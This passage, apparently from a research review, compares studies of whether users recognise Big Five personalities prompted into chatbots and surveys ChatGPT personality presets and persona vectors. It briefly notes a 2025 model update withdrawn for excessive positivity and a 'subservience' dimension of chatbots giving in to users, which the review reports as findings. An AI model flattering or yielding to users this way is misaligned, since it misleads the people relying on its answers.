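Zou and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was one of the best models available at the time but is now several generations old. No one appears to have repeated the whole design with a newer model. The closest later studies cover parts of it, and their results don't all agree.

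Nagao and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they used GPT-5.2 and had a model, instead of users, rate the traits. When they specified no writing style, the neuroticism prompt explained 93% of the variation in expressed neuroticism across roles, while the agreeableness prompt explained 5% of the variation in expressed agreeableness.

The results on agreeableness conflict mostly because the studies were designed differently. Much of the 2.42-point difference in users' ratings probably came from asking for an unkind chatbot, which Nagao and colleagues never did. The conflict over neuroticism is harder to explain. GPT-5.2 may more readily produce anxious-sounding text than GPT-4o, or prompts with words like "self-pitying" may have a stronger effect than five adjectives drawn at random. A model rater may also detect worry in a transcript that a user in the middle of a task would overlook.

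*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) supports the special status of agreeableness, though again without human users. It used adjective prompts to give personalities to language models working in teams. Of the Big Five traits, only agreeableness significantly changed how the models communicated. Adjectives for conscientiousness and openness affected how each model worked, but not how the models communicated. The effect of agreeableness came mainly from adjectives for low agreeableness, such as "unkind", "cold" and "harsh". The paper attributes this to how cooperative models already are by default.

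*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against a fixed order of traits. It changed a model's personality by altering features in its internal activations, without describing any traits in a prompt. People and a model rater then tried to detect the changes in the model's text.

| Trait | People who detected the change correctly | Model rater |
|---|---|---|
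| Conscientiousness | 98% | 94% |
| Neuroticism | 95% | 92% |
| Extraversion | 65% | 74% |
| Agreeableness | 58% | 78% |
| Openness | 30% | 50% |

Openness is again the hardest trait to see, but conscientiousness has moved from near the bottom to the top, and agreeableness has fallen to fourth. So people can recognise conscientiousness in a model's writing when the writing shows enough of it. This makes it more likely that its low score among the 500 chatbots came from the replies, and that GPT-4o wrote nothing very careless in most of the tasks. The people in this study also had an easier job, because they were looking for a personality.

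The drop for agreeableness also has a plausible explanation. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* compared the model's output with reference texts for each trait and found that turning agreeableness down hardly affected the match. The method apparently failed to make the model unkind, so people had little to detect. A prompt that says "extremely unkind" does make GPT-4o unkind, and users notice the change.

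## What other studies found about users recognising intended traits

Other studies in which people judged a chatbot's personality found different traits easiest to recognise. Extraversion was the easiest to recognise in stories written by GPT-4 and the hardest in conversations with GPT-3. These results only partly conflict, because people in the GPT-4 study read long personal stories, while those in the GPT-3 study compared short replies from five chatbots at once.

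### Scripted chatbots

Early studies used chatbots whose designers wrote every reply by hand. An experiment at University College Dublin, published in 2021, used two such chatbots, Makoto and Nasoto, which chatted with students about university life. The researchers designed Makoto to be extraverted and agreeable, and Nasoto to be neither. When a student mentioned how many courses they were taking, Makoto might say "Wow" and ask which was their favourite. Nasoto would ask the same question without the "Wow" and name its own favourite, secure software engineering.

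Seventeen computer science students talked with both chatbots. They described Makoto as friendly and cheery, and Nasoto as formal and passive. Their ratings of the two differed significantly for "attitude/personality" but not for knowledge or quality of conversation, so the wording seems to have changed the personality without making either chatbot look better informed. However, the students did not rate extraversion or agreeableness directly, and the two traits always changed together, so "friendly" could be a response to either. The students' preferences also affected their descriptions. Those who preferred Nasoto called it engaging and natural, and found Makoto bland.

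In *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use*, Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2022) varied only extraversion and added a middle level. Their 34 participants used each of three chatbots for four days on the messaging app Telegram. Every chatbot asked about the day's stresses and then sent a report. The extraverted one wrote long, informal messages with emojis and stretched words such as "perfecttt". The introverted one was brief and formal, used no emojis and preferred rarer words such as "transpire". The average one had neither set of habits.

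After four days with a chatbot, participants rated it from 1 to 5 on the twelve extraversion items of the BFI-2. The extraverted chatbot averaged 4.01, the average one 3.41 and the introverted one 3.32. The last two scores were not significantly different, and both were slightly above the human average of 3.23. Völkel and colleagues warn that meeting all three chatbots may have exaggerated the contrasts between them. The extraverted chatbot's success is therefore a little less certain, but the evidence that the introverted one failed is stronger, since participants couldn't tell it from the average one even after meeting both.

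Participants also described each chatbot in their own words before they saw the questionnaire. They noticed that the introverted chatbot was formal and brief but took this as a sign of professionalism, which is part of conscientiousness. The task may also have made the chatbot seem less introverted, because all three chatbots contacted the user every day and asked personal questions. Völkel and colleagues suggest that a truly introverted chatbot might wait for the user to start. A travel assistant that greets every customer and asks about their plans would have the same problem.

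Participants described even the extraverted chatbot mainly as kind, using 42 words for high agreeableness and only 20 for high extraversion, although the researchers hadn't tried to vary agreeableness. The extraverted style made the chatbot seem cheerful, but the questionnaire showed no meaningful difference between the three chatbots in assertiveness, a facet of extraversion.

### Twenty GPT-3 agents in one messaging app

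Chen (2024) tested prompted personalities with 120 people in Taiwan, using an early version of GPT-3. The study had 20 agents, one male and one female for each end of each Big Five trait. The prompts used plain adjectives without qualifiers, so an agreeable agent was described as "good-natured, compliant, modest, gentle, and cooperative". Participants chatted with five agents at a time on the messaging app LINE, and all five answered every message. After ten turns, the participant rated each agent from 1 to 10 on all five traits.

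The correlations between intended and perceived traits look very small. The right-hand column converts each one into the difference in users' ratings between agents at the two ends of the trait, in standard deviations of those ratings.

| Trait | Correlation | Difference between high and low agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.26 | 1.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Openness | 0.14 | 0.64 |
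| Neuroticism | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | 0.40 |

Chen doesn't report these differences, but they follow from how the study coded the agents. For extraversion, it coded the extraverted agents as 1, the introverted ones as −1 and all the others as 0. Each trait therefore had two agents at 1, two at −1 and sixteen at 0. The correlation includes ratings of the sixteen agents whose prompts didn't mention the trait, so it is low even if users can easily tell the other four apart.

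The conversion takes two steps. The variance of the codes is the average of their squares:

variance = (2 × 1² + 2 × (−1)² + 16 × 0²) / 20 = 0.2

In a linear regression, a one-point increase in the code changes the rating by the correlation divided by the standard deviation of the codes, √0.2. The two ends of a trait are two points apart, so:

difference = 2 × correlation / √0.2

For agreeableness, the unrounded correlation of 0.256 gives a difference of 2 × 0.256 / 0.447, or 1.14. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 a large difference, so users clearly noticed whether an agent was agreeable. For extraversion, the difference of 0.40 is small to moderate. The conversion makes every effect look larger but doesn't change the order of the traits. Agreeableness comes first, as it did among the 500 chatbots.

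The design may have hidden part of the effect. Every agent had a photograph of a happy face, which could make even an introverted one look outgoing. Each participant also gave 100 personality ratings and 320 answers to a usability questionnaire, 16 for each agent. Tired participants give noisier ratings, which lowers both the correlations and the converted differences. The model was also much weaker than its successors.

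### Stories by GPT-4

Jiang and colleagues used written stories instead of conversations. They gave GPT-4 one word for each Big Five trait, such as "extroverted" or "antagonistic", and asked for an 800-word personal story that didn't mention those traits. Almost a third of the stories mentioned them anyway. The researchers picked 32 that didn't, one for each combination of traits, and had five people rate the writer of each story from 1 to 5.

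Individual readers who didn't know that a model had written the stories judged extraversion correctly 68% of the time and agreeableness 51% of the time. For the other traits they were right about half the time, which Jiang and colleagues describe as close to random. That description may understate how well the readers did, because a rating of 3 counted as neutral. If neutral ratings were scored as wrong, someone rating at random would be right less than half the time.

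Majority votes were more accurate than single readers, at 84% for extraversion and 69% for agreeableness, so the stories contained signs of personality that single readers often missed. A company can't rely on majority votes, though, because each customer forms an impression alone.

Other readers knew the writer was a model. The next table shows how strongly each group's ratings correlated with the personas' questionnaire scores, which closely followed the prompts.

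| Trait | Readers who didn't know | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Openness | 0.22 | Not significant |

When readers knew that a model had written the text, the link weakened much more for extraversion than for agreeableness. The drop for extraversion is probably not due to chance, while the changes in conscientiousness and neuroticism could easily be. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause to future research. Readers may dismiss a model's stories about parties and friends as invented, but still respond to a kind or hostile tone. The right-hand column is the better guide for most companies, since their customers usually know they are talking to a machine.

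These readers still recognised extraversion best, perhaps because the writer of a personal story can choose which events to describe, unlike in a chat about a customer's trip. An extravert can describe a crowded party, and an introvert can describe a quiet afternoon with a book.

### A robot in a drawing game

More recent studies give the chatbot a body or a voice. The main experiment in *Robots with Attitudes* put the two personalities from its pre-study into a humanoid robot. Each of the 63 participants met either the agreeable or the non-agreeable version. The robot played an art teacher and had to guess what the participant was drawing within 30 seconds. It commented on each of the twelve drawings, and participants could chat with it between rounds. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, generated everything the robot said.

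Participants rated the robot from 1 to 7 on the same ten-item questionnaire that people in the pre-study had filled in after reading a finished chat. The table shows how much higher the agreeable version scored with each group.

| Trait | 66 people who read a chat | 63 people who played with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 2.62 | 2.00 |
| Emotional stability | 2.06 | 1.88 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.17 | No significant difference |

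The difference in agreeableness was slightly smaller in person, although the researchers had expected a stronger effect. With groups of this size, the drop could be chance. The researchers also designed the robot's movements to match each personality. After a correct guess, the agreeable version nodded, raised its arms and looked happy. After a wrong one, the non-agreeable version covered its face with its hand and looked angry. The ratings therefore can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the movements.

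Players, like readers, also saw the non-agreeable version as less emotionally stable. The researchers think its snide remarks made it seem less calm. If so, people can perceive neuroticism in a chatbot that is only rude, and a high neuroticism rating doesn't prove that a prompt meant to make a chatbot anxious has worked.

The effect on conscientiousness probably disappeared because of the task. In the written chat, the non-agreeable chatbot showed little interest in the guessing game, so it looked unreliable. In the drawing game, a separate image-recognition program supplied the guesses for both versions, and they did about equally well. The agreeable robot guessed 6.6 drawings correctly and the other 6.4. A blunt travel assistant could likewise seem well organised if a dependable booking system handles most of its tasks.

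### An animated character

In *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?*, Han, Kwon and colleagues (2025) let the model choose the body language as well as the words. They gave GPT-4o-mini a personality, a situation and a list of possible actions, such as "smile broadly", "avert gaze" and "gesture widely". For each reply, it wrote the words and picked accompanying actions. Other software animated a male character and produced the speech.

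The researchers created an extraverted and an introverted version of a character and filmed both in two scenes. In one, the character was a buyer arguing with a seller over a refund. In the other, it answered friendly questions meant to help strangers get to know each other. Another model played the character's partner in both scenes. Thirty people watched videos from one of the scenes, and each saw both versions.

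Viewers rated the extraverted version as more extraverted, and the difference was far too large to be chance. About 60% said the character's words had influenced them most, 15% to 20% said its nonverbal behaviour had, and the rest said both had influenced them equally. Among the verbal cues, they most often picked the manner of speaking. Few picked the length of the replies, although the extraverted version averaged 91 words in the friendly scene and the introverted one 56. People don't always know what has influenced them, so length may have mattered more than the viewers thought.

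Han and colleagues also ran the words alone through a program that labels text as extraverted or not. In the friendly scene, it labelled 97.5% of the extraverted version's lines as extraverted, compared with 50% of the introverted version's. In the argument, it labelled 68% of each version's lines as extraverted. Human viewers' perceptions did not differ reliably between the scenes, possibly because the face and voice still conveyed the personality when the words didn't. However, 30 viewers split between two scenes are too few to rule out a difference.

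The result is encouraging for designers, but the test was easy because viewers only watched and compared two extremes of a single trait. The researchers had also chosen a different voice for each version after a pilot study with 15 people, so some of the contrast came from their choice of voices rather than from the prompt. Han and colleagues plan a later test with live conversation, which would be closer to what a customer experiences.

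### Voice as a separate source of personality

A voice can suggest a personality regardless of the prompt. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) examines how well people can recognise extraversion from voice alone. The study uses four synthetic voices based on human recordings: an introverted and an extraverted woman, and an introverted and an extraverted man.

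Whether users recognise an intended trait may depend on the gender of the voice. *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) cites earlier research finding that people can tell extraverted female agents from introverted ones, but that the difference between male agents is often not significant. Its own experiment, with 146 people, fits that pattern. The 77 who judged female voices found the extraverted one more likeable and more animated, while the 69 who judged male voices showed no significant preference.

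This is only indirect evidence about recognition, because "likeable" and "animated" aren't ratings of extraversion. Finding a significant result for one gender but not the other also doesn't establish that the two differ without a direct comparison. Still, a travel company that gives its "extremely energetic" assistant a voice should test the wording and voice together, because a flat voice could cancel out lively wording, and rewriting the prompt wouldn't fix that.

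### Whether users see extraversion as a separate trait

Studies disagree about extraversion more than about any other trait. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), a study of older adults and conversational AI, reviews earlier work and lists extraversion and agreeableness among the traits people perceive most easily in text and voice agents. But extraversion came last in the GPT-3 study, and Zou and colleagues' users often failed to notice it.

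One reason is that the earlier studies rarely compared all five traits. *Vibe Check* notes that most varied only one or two traits or used only extreme levels, and most relied on scripted dialogue. A study that varies only extraversion can show that people notice it, but not that they notice it more easily than conscientiousness. Researchers have also tended to choose extraversion because it shows clearly in human behaviour, so it has had more chances to be listed as a perceptible trait.

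Another possibility is that users don't separate extraversion from friendliness. Dregger and colleagues collected ratings from 395 people in three experiments and looked for groups of items that people answered in similar ways. Agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over from human personality to chatbots, but extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension. Participants in Völkel and colleagues' study, who called the extraverted chatbot friendly more often than outgoing, may not have separated the two traits either. If so, a prompt for high extraversion could change users' impressions and still score poorly on an extraversion scale.

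Studies of how people react to a chatbot can't establish whether they recognise its intended traits. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), for example, people trusted pessimistic agents less than optimistic ones, but that doesn't show which Big Five trait they perceived.

### The studies side by side

This table leaves out the studies that didn't test whether people could tell intended personalities apart. The voice experiment is included as indirect evidence.

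| Study | Chatbot | Design | People | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University College Dublin, 2021 | Scripted, extraversion and agreeableness together | Chatted with both versions | 17 | Own words and a general personality rating | Noticed a difference, but the traits can't be separated |
| Völkel and colleagues | Scripted, three levels of extraversion | Used all three for four days each | 34 | BFI-2, 1 to 5 | 4.01, 3.41 and 3.32, so no convincing introvert |
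| Chen | GPT-3, both ends of five traits | Chatted with all 20 agents | 120 | One rating per trait, 1 to 10 | Agreeableness clearest, extraversion weakest |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4, all five traits at once | Read stories | Five raters per story | One rating per trait, 1 to 5 | Extraversion clearest, then agreeableness |
| *Robots with Attitudes*, pre-study | Vicuna, agreeableness | Read one chat | 66 | Ten items, 1 to 7 | Difference of 2.62 |
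| *Robots with Attitudes*, main study | Vicuna in a robot, agreeableness | Played with one version | 63 | Ten items, 1 to 7 | Difference of 2.00 |
| Han and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini in an animated character, extraversion | Watched both versions | 30 | Rating of extraversion | Clear difference |
| *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* | Synthetic voices, extraversion | Listened to voices | 146 | Likeability and animation | Difference for female voices only |

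### Why the results differ

Comparison helps people notice a trait, but it isn't enough. Han and colleagues' viewers saw two opposite characters and easily told them apart, while Chen's participants could compare five agents in the same chat and still barely noticed extraversion. People seem to notice agreeableness without a comparison, since it was obvious to those who met only one robot and to Zou and colleagues' users, who each met one chatbot. Most people know what ordinary politeness looks like and can judge a rude reply against that, but they may have no such standard for how talkative a travel assistant should be.

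The wording of the prompt matters too, though these studies can't isolate its effect. Zou and colleagues used five adjectives, each preceded by "extremely", Chen used plain adjectives, and Jiang and colleagues used a single word per trait. If stronger wording were the main influence, extraversion should have been weakest in the GPT-4 stories, but it was strongest there. The better model and the freedom of a personal story apparently made up for the shorter prompt. To measure the effect of wording, researchers would have to test prompts of different strength on the same model and task.

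More time with a chatbot gives people more evidence of a trait only if its replies show signs of that trait. People who used Völkel and colleagues' introverted chatbot for four days didn't see it as introverted, because each message repeated the formal style they had already read as professional. People can learn more about a writer from an 800-word story than from four days of questions about stress. Designers are therefore likely to help users recognise a trait more by adding situations in which it can show than by making the conversation longer.

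It is less clear whether people judge a chatbot's personality better or worse when they take part in the conversation than when they read it. *Robots with Attitudes* tested both with the same model and found similar results for agreeableness, but the task and the robot's body also differed between the two tests. A fairer test would have one person chat with an assistant while another reads the same messages as they arrive, then ask both to rate its personality. Since both would see the same replies, any consistent difference in their ratings would come from taking part.

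## How people form an impression of a chatbot's personality

Users infer a chatbot's personality from its messages, much as people infer each other's from behaviour. In 1995, the psychologist David Funder proposed the Realistic Accuracy Model to explain when people judge personality accurately. The model also helps explain why users see some of a chatbot's intended traits and miss others. The questionnaires may also account for part of the gap between the intended and perceived traits, because users can form a clear impression that doesn't fit the Big Five.

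### The four steps of an accurate judgement

According to *Accurate Personality Judgment*, Funder's later summary of the model, for a judgement to be accurate, the person must do something that reflects the trait where the judge can see it, and the judge must notice it and read it as a sign of the right trait. In *An Other Perspective on Personality*, Connelly and Ones (2010) tested predictions they drew from the model in three meta-analyses of personality ratings by observers such as family, friends and strangers.

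A user judges a trait accurately only if all four steps succeed. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the user would judge the trait accurately only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Agreeableness is easy for users to perceive. Almost any message from the travel assistant can be worded kindly or unkindly, so the model can show the trait in nearly every reply, in text the customer has to read anyway. A remark such as "That's a silly plan" is hard to overlook, and most people would read it as unfriendly.

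Judging a chatbot's conscientiousness can fail at every step. If the assistant writes a tidy, time-stamped itinerary whether its prompt calls it careful or careless, the itinerary can't help the customer tell the two versions apart. The careful version might also check the opening times twice, but the customer would see only the times. The customer may discover a careless mistake only on reaching a closed museum, days after filling in the questionnaire. People who judge each other can wait for such evidence. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, gives the example of a student who seems conscientious and then arrives on time for almost every class over three semesters.

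Even a visible mistake may go unnoticed, because the customer has to add up the prices to find a wrong total. Taking part in the conversation may make mistakes harder to notice. In research on pairs of people, those who only watched an interaction judged conscientiousness and openness better than those who took part. A customer who does find the wrong total may blame a software fault rather than a careless personality.

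Studies of voice assistants show which qualities people mention unprompted. For *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*, Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020) had 30 people try Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in a lab and then describe each one's personality. Ninety percent said "helpful" and 67% said "friendly". These two words were also the most common in a separate survey of 135 people. The ten most common words in each study included "polite" and "nice", but not "organised", "careful" or "reliable". The lab tasks partly explain this, since playing a song or telling a joke gives an assistant little chance to show that it is organised.

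Even when there is a perception gap, the user may have judged the chatbot accurately. Psychologists test personality judgements by checking whether judges agree with each other and whether their judgements predict behaviour. A customer who reads three tidy itineraries from the assistant prompted to be "extremely disorganised" and calls it organised is wrong about the prompt, but will probably predict correctly that the fourth itinerary will be tidy.

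Accuracy also depends on who is judging. In the phishing experiment by Dregger and colleagues, participants rated how manipulative and controlling the assistant seemed. Their ratings didn't differ reliably between versions of the assistant, but varied with how inclined each person was to see human qualities in machines. This inclination accounted for about 15% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. It was low on average among the participants, so the figure may not hold for other users.

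### What users expect from the role

Customers expect a travel assistant to be polite and organised before it writes anything, because the job calls for it. Some will credit a tidy itinerary to the job and form no opinion about the assistant's personality. Others will see no evidence either way and call the assistant organised because travel planners usually are. Both reactions make versions prompted to be careful or careless look alike, but the first should pull ratings towards the middle of the scale and the second should push them up.

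Users in the 500-chatbot study rated even the chatbots prompted to be careless above the midpoint of the conscientiousness scale. Either users rated what they expected of a chatbot, or the chatbots really were fairly organised. Asking people to rate a chatbot before they use it would show how much of the score comes from expectation.

People's expectations of a chatbot change with its role. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality while discussing a stressful deadline, a nightmare or a difficult team. The settings people chose differed between the three topics in ways that matched roles such as helper or guide, but people wanted a decent, engaged and useful chatbot for all of them. Wang (2024) makes a similar distinction for workplaces in *Designing Engaging Personalities for Conversational AI Agents to Enhance Employee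 Interaction*. Employees expect an assistant to give accurate information, but they mainly expect a chatbot that collects their ideas to make the task easy.

People notice behaviour that breaks their expectations more than behaviour that meets them. When Dregger and colleagues showed people a chatbot handling a returned package, the deliberately unhelpful version stood out on all four qualities they measured. The medium and highly service-oriented versions differed reliably on only one, the quality of the interaction. With fewer than 30 people per version, the experiment could have missed modest differences, but the pattern fits the results for personality. Quietness is less noticeable than rudeness because people expect politeness in almost any service role, whereas a quiet manner breaks few expectations and can seem professional.

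A chatbot's task can also make its behaviour more uniform. Dregger and colleagues tested three versions of their phishing assistant with personalities ranging from very robotic to very human-like, and a fourth with no personality prompt. In the sample greetings, the most robotic version announced that it had detected a human, while the most human-like one was casual and used a smiley. Users noticed the difference, rating the most robotic version 4.06 for machine-likeness and the most human-like one 2.30. But they found all four versions monotonous, with scores between 3.58 and 4.21 that didn't differ reliably. Every version had to follow the same decision tree for checking an email, which probably made even the casual one predictable.

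### When one impression colours the others

People who like someone tend to rate that person favourably on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. A customer who finds the travel assistant charming may also call it reliable without checking any of the opening times it gave. A prompt for agreeableness would then seem to raise conscientiousness and emotional stability too. In *Robots with Attitudes*, people who read the agreeable chatbot's conversation also rated it higher on those two traits.

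However, the effect on conscientiousness disappeared in the drawing game, perhaps because direct evidence of the robot's performance outweighed the general impression. The five traits were also mostly more distinct in users' ratings of the 500 chatbots than in the chatbots' self-reports.

In the phishing experiment, Dregger and colleagues found seven groups of related items in people's ratings. The strongest correlation between any two groups was 0.35, for agreeableness and service orientation. If users had based every rating on how much they liked the assistant, the correlations would have been much higher. Liking may still have had a moderate influence across the ratings (a halo effect), since noise in the ratings can hide it.

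Another experiment by Dregger and colleagues shows how a broad impression can make narrower ones harder to tell apart. 172 people asked for film recommendations from one of five versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. Three used different kinds of humour, one was serious and one had no personality prompt. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Version | Good-natured humour | Aggressive humour |
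|---|---|---|
| Good-natured | 3.04 | 2.29 |
| Self-mocking | 3.47 | 2.25 |
| Aggressive | 2.87 | 4.00 |
| Serious | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| No personality prompt | 2.09 | 1.88 |

Users recognised the aggressive humour clearly, and only in the version designed to have it. But they saw good-natured humour in all three joking versions, even the one that made fun of them. This is partly because one questionnaire item for good-natured humour describes a "funny jokester", which fits any chatbot that jokes a lot. The result still resembles the one for agreeableness, where users easily identified hostile behaviour.

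A better test for a halo effect would change the outcome of a conversation but not its wording. Two groups could read the same chat with the travel assistant, and one group would then learn that the hotel had no record of the booking. If that group rated the assistant as less kind than the other group did, their worse general impression of it would be the likely cause.

### Eight dimensions from a GPT-3 chatbot

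In the studies so far, users mostly rated traits that psychologists had chosen. Kovačević, Holz and colleagues (2024), in *The Personality Dimensions GPT-3 Expresses During Human-Chatbot Interactions*, started instead from users' own words. They had 86 people use a GPT-3 chatbot for three weeks and collected 147 words or phrases describing its personality. Another 425 people then rated these descriptors in an online survey.

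The researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. If people who call a chatbot "precise" also tend to call it "logical", the two words probably reflect one underlying dimension. Psychologists identified the Big Five the same way. For the chatbot, the method produced eight dimensions, which only partly matched human personality models. The table explains them in everyday terms, and the comparisons with the Big Five are approximate.

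| Dimension | What a high score suggests about the travel assistant | Closest Big Five trait |
|---|---|---|
| Decency | It is polite and respects the customer's wishes | Agreeableness |
| Profoundness | It gives thoughtful answers with some depth | Openness or conscientiousness |
| Instability | It changes its tone or contradicts itself without warning | Neuroticism |
| Vibrancy | It is lively and playful | Extraversion |
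| Engagement | It shows interest in the customer and keeps the conversation going | Extraversion or agreeableness |
| Neuroticism | It worries about missed connections | Neuroticism |
| Serviceability | It is efficient, informative and precise | Conscientiousness, in part |
| Subservience | It gives in whenever the customer objects | None, though it overlaps with agreeableness |

Instability and neuroticism came out as separate dimensions. In people, moodiness and anxiety belong to the same Big Five trait, but a chatbot can contradict itself from one message to the next without sounding worried. The subservience dimension distinguishes kindness from giving in to the user, which matters for chatbots that agree too readily. Dregger and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew a model update in 2025 after users complained about its excessive positivity. On a Big Five questionnaire, that model might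 simply have scored as very agreeable.

Serviceability may explain why conscientiousness is so hard to find in users' ratings. Its descriptors include "organized" and "precise", which would suggest conscientiousness in a person, alongside "functional" and "informative", which describe a good product. Users may well notice that the travel assistant is organised but take this to mean that the product works properly. Serviceability also includes "assertive", which belongs to extraversion in people.

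### The earlier model for voice assistants

Völkel and colleagues had found a similar mixture in voice assistants. Besides the lab study and survey, they searched 30,000 online reviews for descriptions of the assistants. They combined the results with Goldberg's adjectives for human personality and reduced the list to 349 adjectives. Another 744 people used these to rate Alexa, Google Assistant or Siri. Because the list included words for human traits, the study was a fair test of whether the Big Five would appear in the ratings.

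Völkel and colleagues instead found ten dimensions of personality in voice assistants. Four concern how sociable the assistant seems: approachable, social-inclined, social-assisting and social-entertaining. Three are negative: confrontational, unstable and dysfunctional. The other three are serviceable, artificial and self-conscious. "Organized", "thorough" and "dependable" again fell under serviceable, with "useful" and "user-friendly". The personality model for GPT-3 had no separate dimension for artificiality, perhaps because GPT-3 conversed more like a person than the voice assistants did.

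Both models have a limitation that matters for personality prompts. The Big Five came from ratings of many different people, whereas these models come from ratings of one chatbot and three voice assistants. The models' dimensions therefore largely reflect how opinions of the same product differ. Chatbots with deliberately different personalities might produce other dimensions, but no one seems to have run this kind of analysis on a large set of them.

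### Whether to keep the Big Five

The best argument for using the Big Five is that it makes results comparable. Researchers can compare the 500-chatbot study with the GPT-3 agents and the GPT-4 stories only because all three used the same five traits. Comparison is already difficult because chatbot researchers define and measure personality inconsistently (Heppner, 2024). The Big Five also provides questionnaires that psychologists have tested for decades and the adjectives that designers put in their prompts.

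The models made for chatbots differ. Völkel and colleagues found ten dimensions, Kovačević and colleagues eight, and Contreras five. Dregger and colleagues argue that some of these are familiar traits under new names. Approachable, social-inclined and social-assisting, for example, all resemble agreeableness. Kovačević and colleagues used only five dimensions in a later study on prompting: vibrancy, conscientiousness, civility, artificiality and neuroticism. Apart from artificiality, these look much like the Big Five without openness.

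The case against using the Big Five for chatbots is that its questionnaire items and its five-trait structure both fit them poorly. Dregger and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Zierahn and colleagues assessed how well questionnaire items suit language models. The IPIP-NEO-120, one of the questionnaires used for the 500 chatbots' self-reports, scored 0.29 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.80. Versions rewritten for language models scored much better, but the answers still didn't group into the five expected traits.

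de Winter (2024) had GPT-4 complete a questionnaire as 2,000 invented characters, and the answers divided clearly into five groups, matching the five traits. This shows that the model has learned how traits go together in people, but not that users organise their impressions of a chatbot in the same way.

Participants in the phishing experiment, whose ratings had not grouped into the Big Five traits, also considered the Big Five items less suitable for the assistant than items written for machines. On average, 31 people rejected each Big Five item and 20 rejected each machine item. The machine questionnaire was also much more reliable than the Big Five scales, with alphas of 0.74 to 0.93. But the reliability comparison favours the machine questionnaire, because Dregger and colleagues grouped its items according to patterns in the same data, while they scored the Big Five items in their standard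 groups.

Their own model was not stable either. Conscientiousness emerged as a dimension only in the film experiment, and honesty only in the phishing one. They kept five dimensions that appeared in both: agreeableness, humour, artificiality, service orientation and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate and control the user). Only agreeableness comes from the Big Five. It included the lively side of extraversion, which supports the suspicion that users treat cheerfulness as a form of kindness.

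The choice therefore depends on what the designer wants to know. A designer who writes "extremely organised" in a prompt has to ask users about organisation. Users of the 500 chatbots could tell careful travel planners from careless ones when rating them on ordinary Big Five items. To learn what users notice unprompted, the designer should ask them to describe the assistant in their own words before a questionnaire suggests any traits. If they call the careful version "efficient" and the careless one "buggy", the prompt has affected their impression even if the conscientiousness scores are close.

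## How well people predict the chatbot they are configuring

Many users now set a chatbot's personality themselves, by picking a preset, moving a slider or writing their own instructions. They know which traits they want, but they have to guess how the chatbot will behave. In the main study of such guesses, people misjudged most traits. However, the study compared their guesses with measurements taken inside the model, not with anything the chatbot wrote.

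### What users can set

As of late 2026, ChatGPT has a default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. According to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025), earlier choices included Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and OpenAI added five of the current presets with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI executive Fidji Simo explained in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that a single default "clearly can't meet everyone's needs". OpenAI also credits feedback from users who preferred the warmth of the older GPT-4o.

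OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes four further style settings (warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis), each of which users can set to More, Default or Less. Less warmth should make the tone more neutral without making the answer shorter or less complete. Warmth is close to agreeableness, and enthusiasm is close to extraversion. No setting corresponds to conscientiousness, although more headers and lists may make a reply look organised. Users who want something else can write custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) suggests using for preferences about tone and level of detail.

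Seven styles and four settings with three options each give 567 combinations (7 × 3⁴), not counting custom instructions. OpenAI's sample replies show the settings one at a time, so a user who wants a Cynical assistant with extra warmth has to try that combination to see what its replies are like.

Even a single preset can surprise people. OpenAI describes Professional as formal and precise, but its sample answer about teaching a raccoon tennis mentions a "furry little Serena Williams". Presets also have little influence on some kinds of text. Someone who picks Quirky and asks for a complaint to an airline should get an ordinary letter, because ChatGPT fits emails, code and similar material to the request. The default personality can also change, as it did for users who had chosen no preset when OpenAI updated a system prompt in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

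Other products let people create whole characters. Character.AI's users had created over 2.7 million chatbots by 2023, and the company had reported more than 20 million monthly users by 2025. Researchers have built similar tools. CloChat lets users specify a character's background, interests, way of speaking and appearance, and ChatLab lets them combine an avatar and a voice with a written description.

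### How a persona vector turns a prompt into a score

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a tool that estimates a chatbot's traits from its system prompt, before the chatbot writes anything. The tool uses the model's activations, the numbers the model calculates at each layer as it processes text. Some traits correspond to a direction in these numbers, called a persona vector, and text whose activations lie further along it tends to express more of the trait.

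Karny and colleagues made eight persona vectors for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. They made the one for empathy as follows:

1. Another model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five pairs of contrasting system prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asked for "compassion and genuine care" and the second for "detachment".
2. Haiku also wrote 40 questions about situations that call for empathy, such as a close friend losing a job. Llama answered each question under all ten prompts, which produced 400 replies.
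3. GPT-4.1-mini rated the empathy in each reply from 0 to 100. The researchers kept replies to the empathetic prompts only if they scored above 50, and replies to the cold prompts only if they scored below 50.
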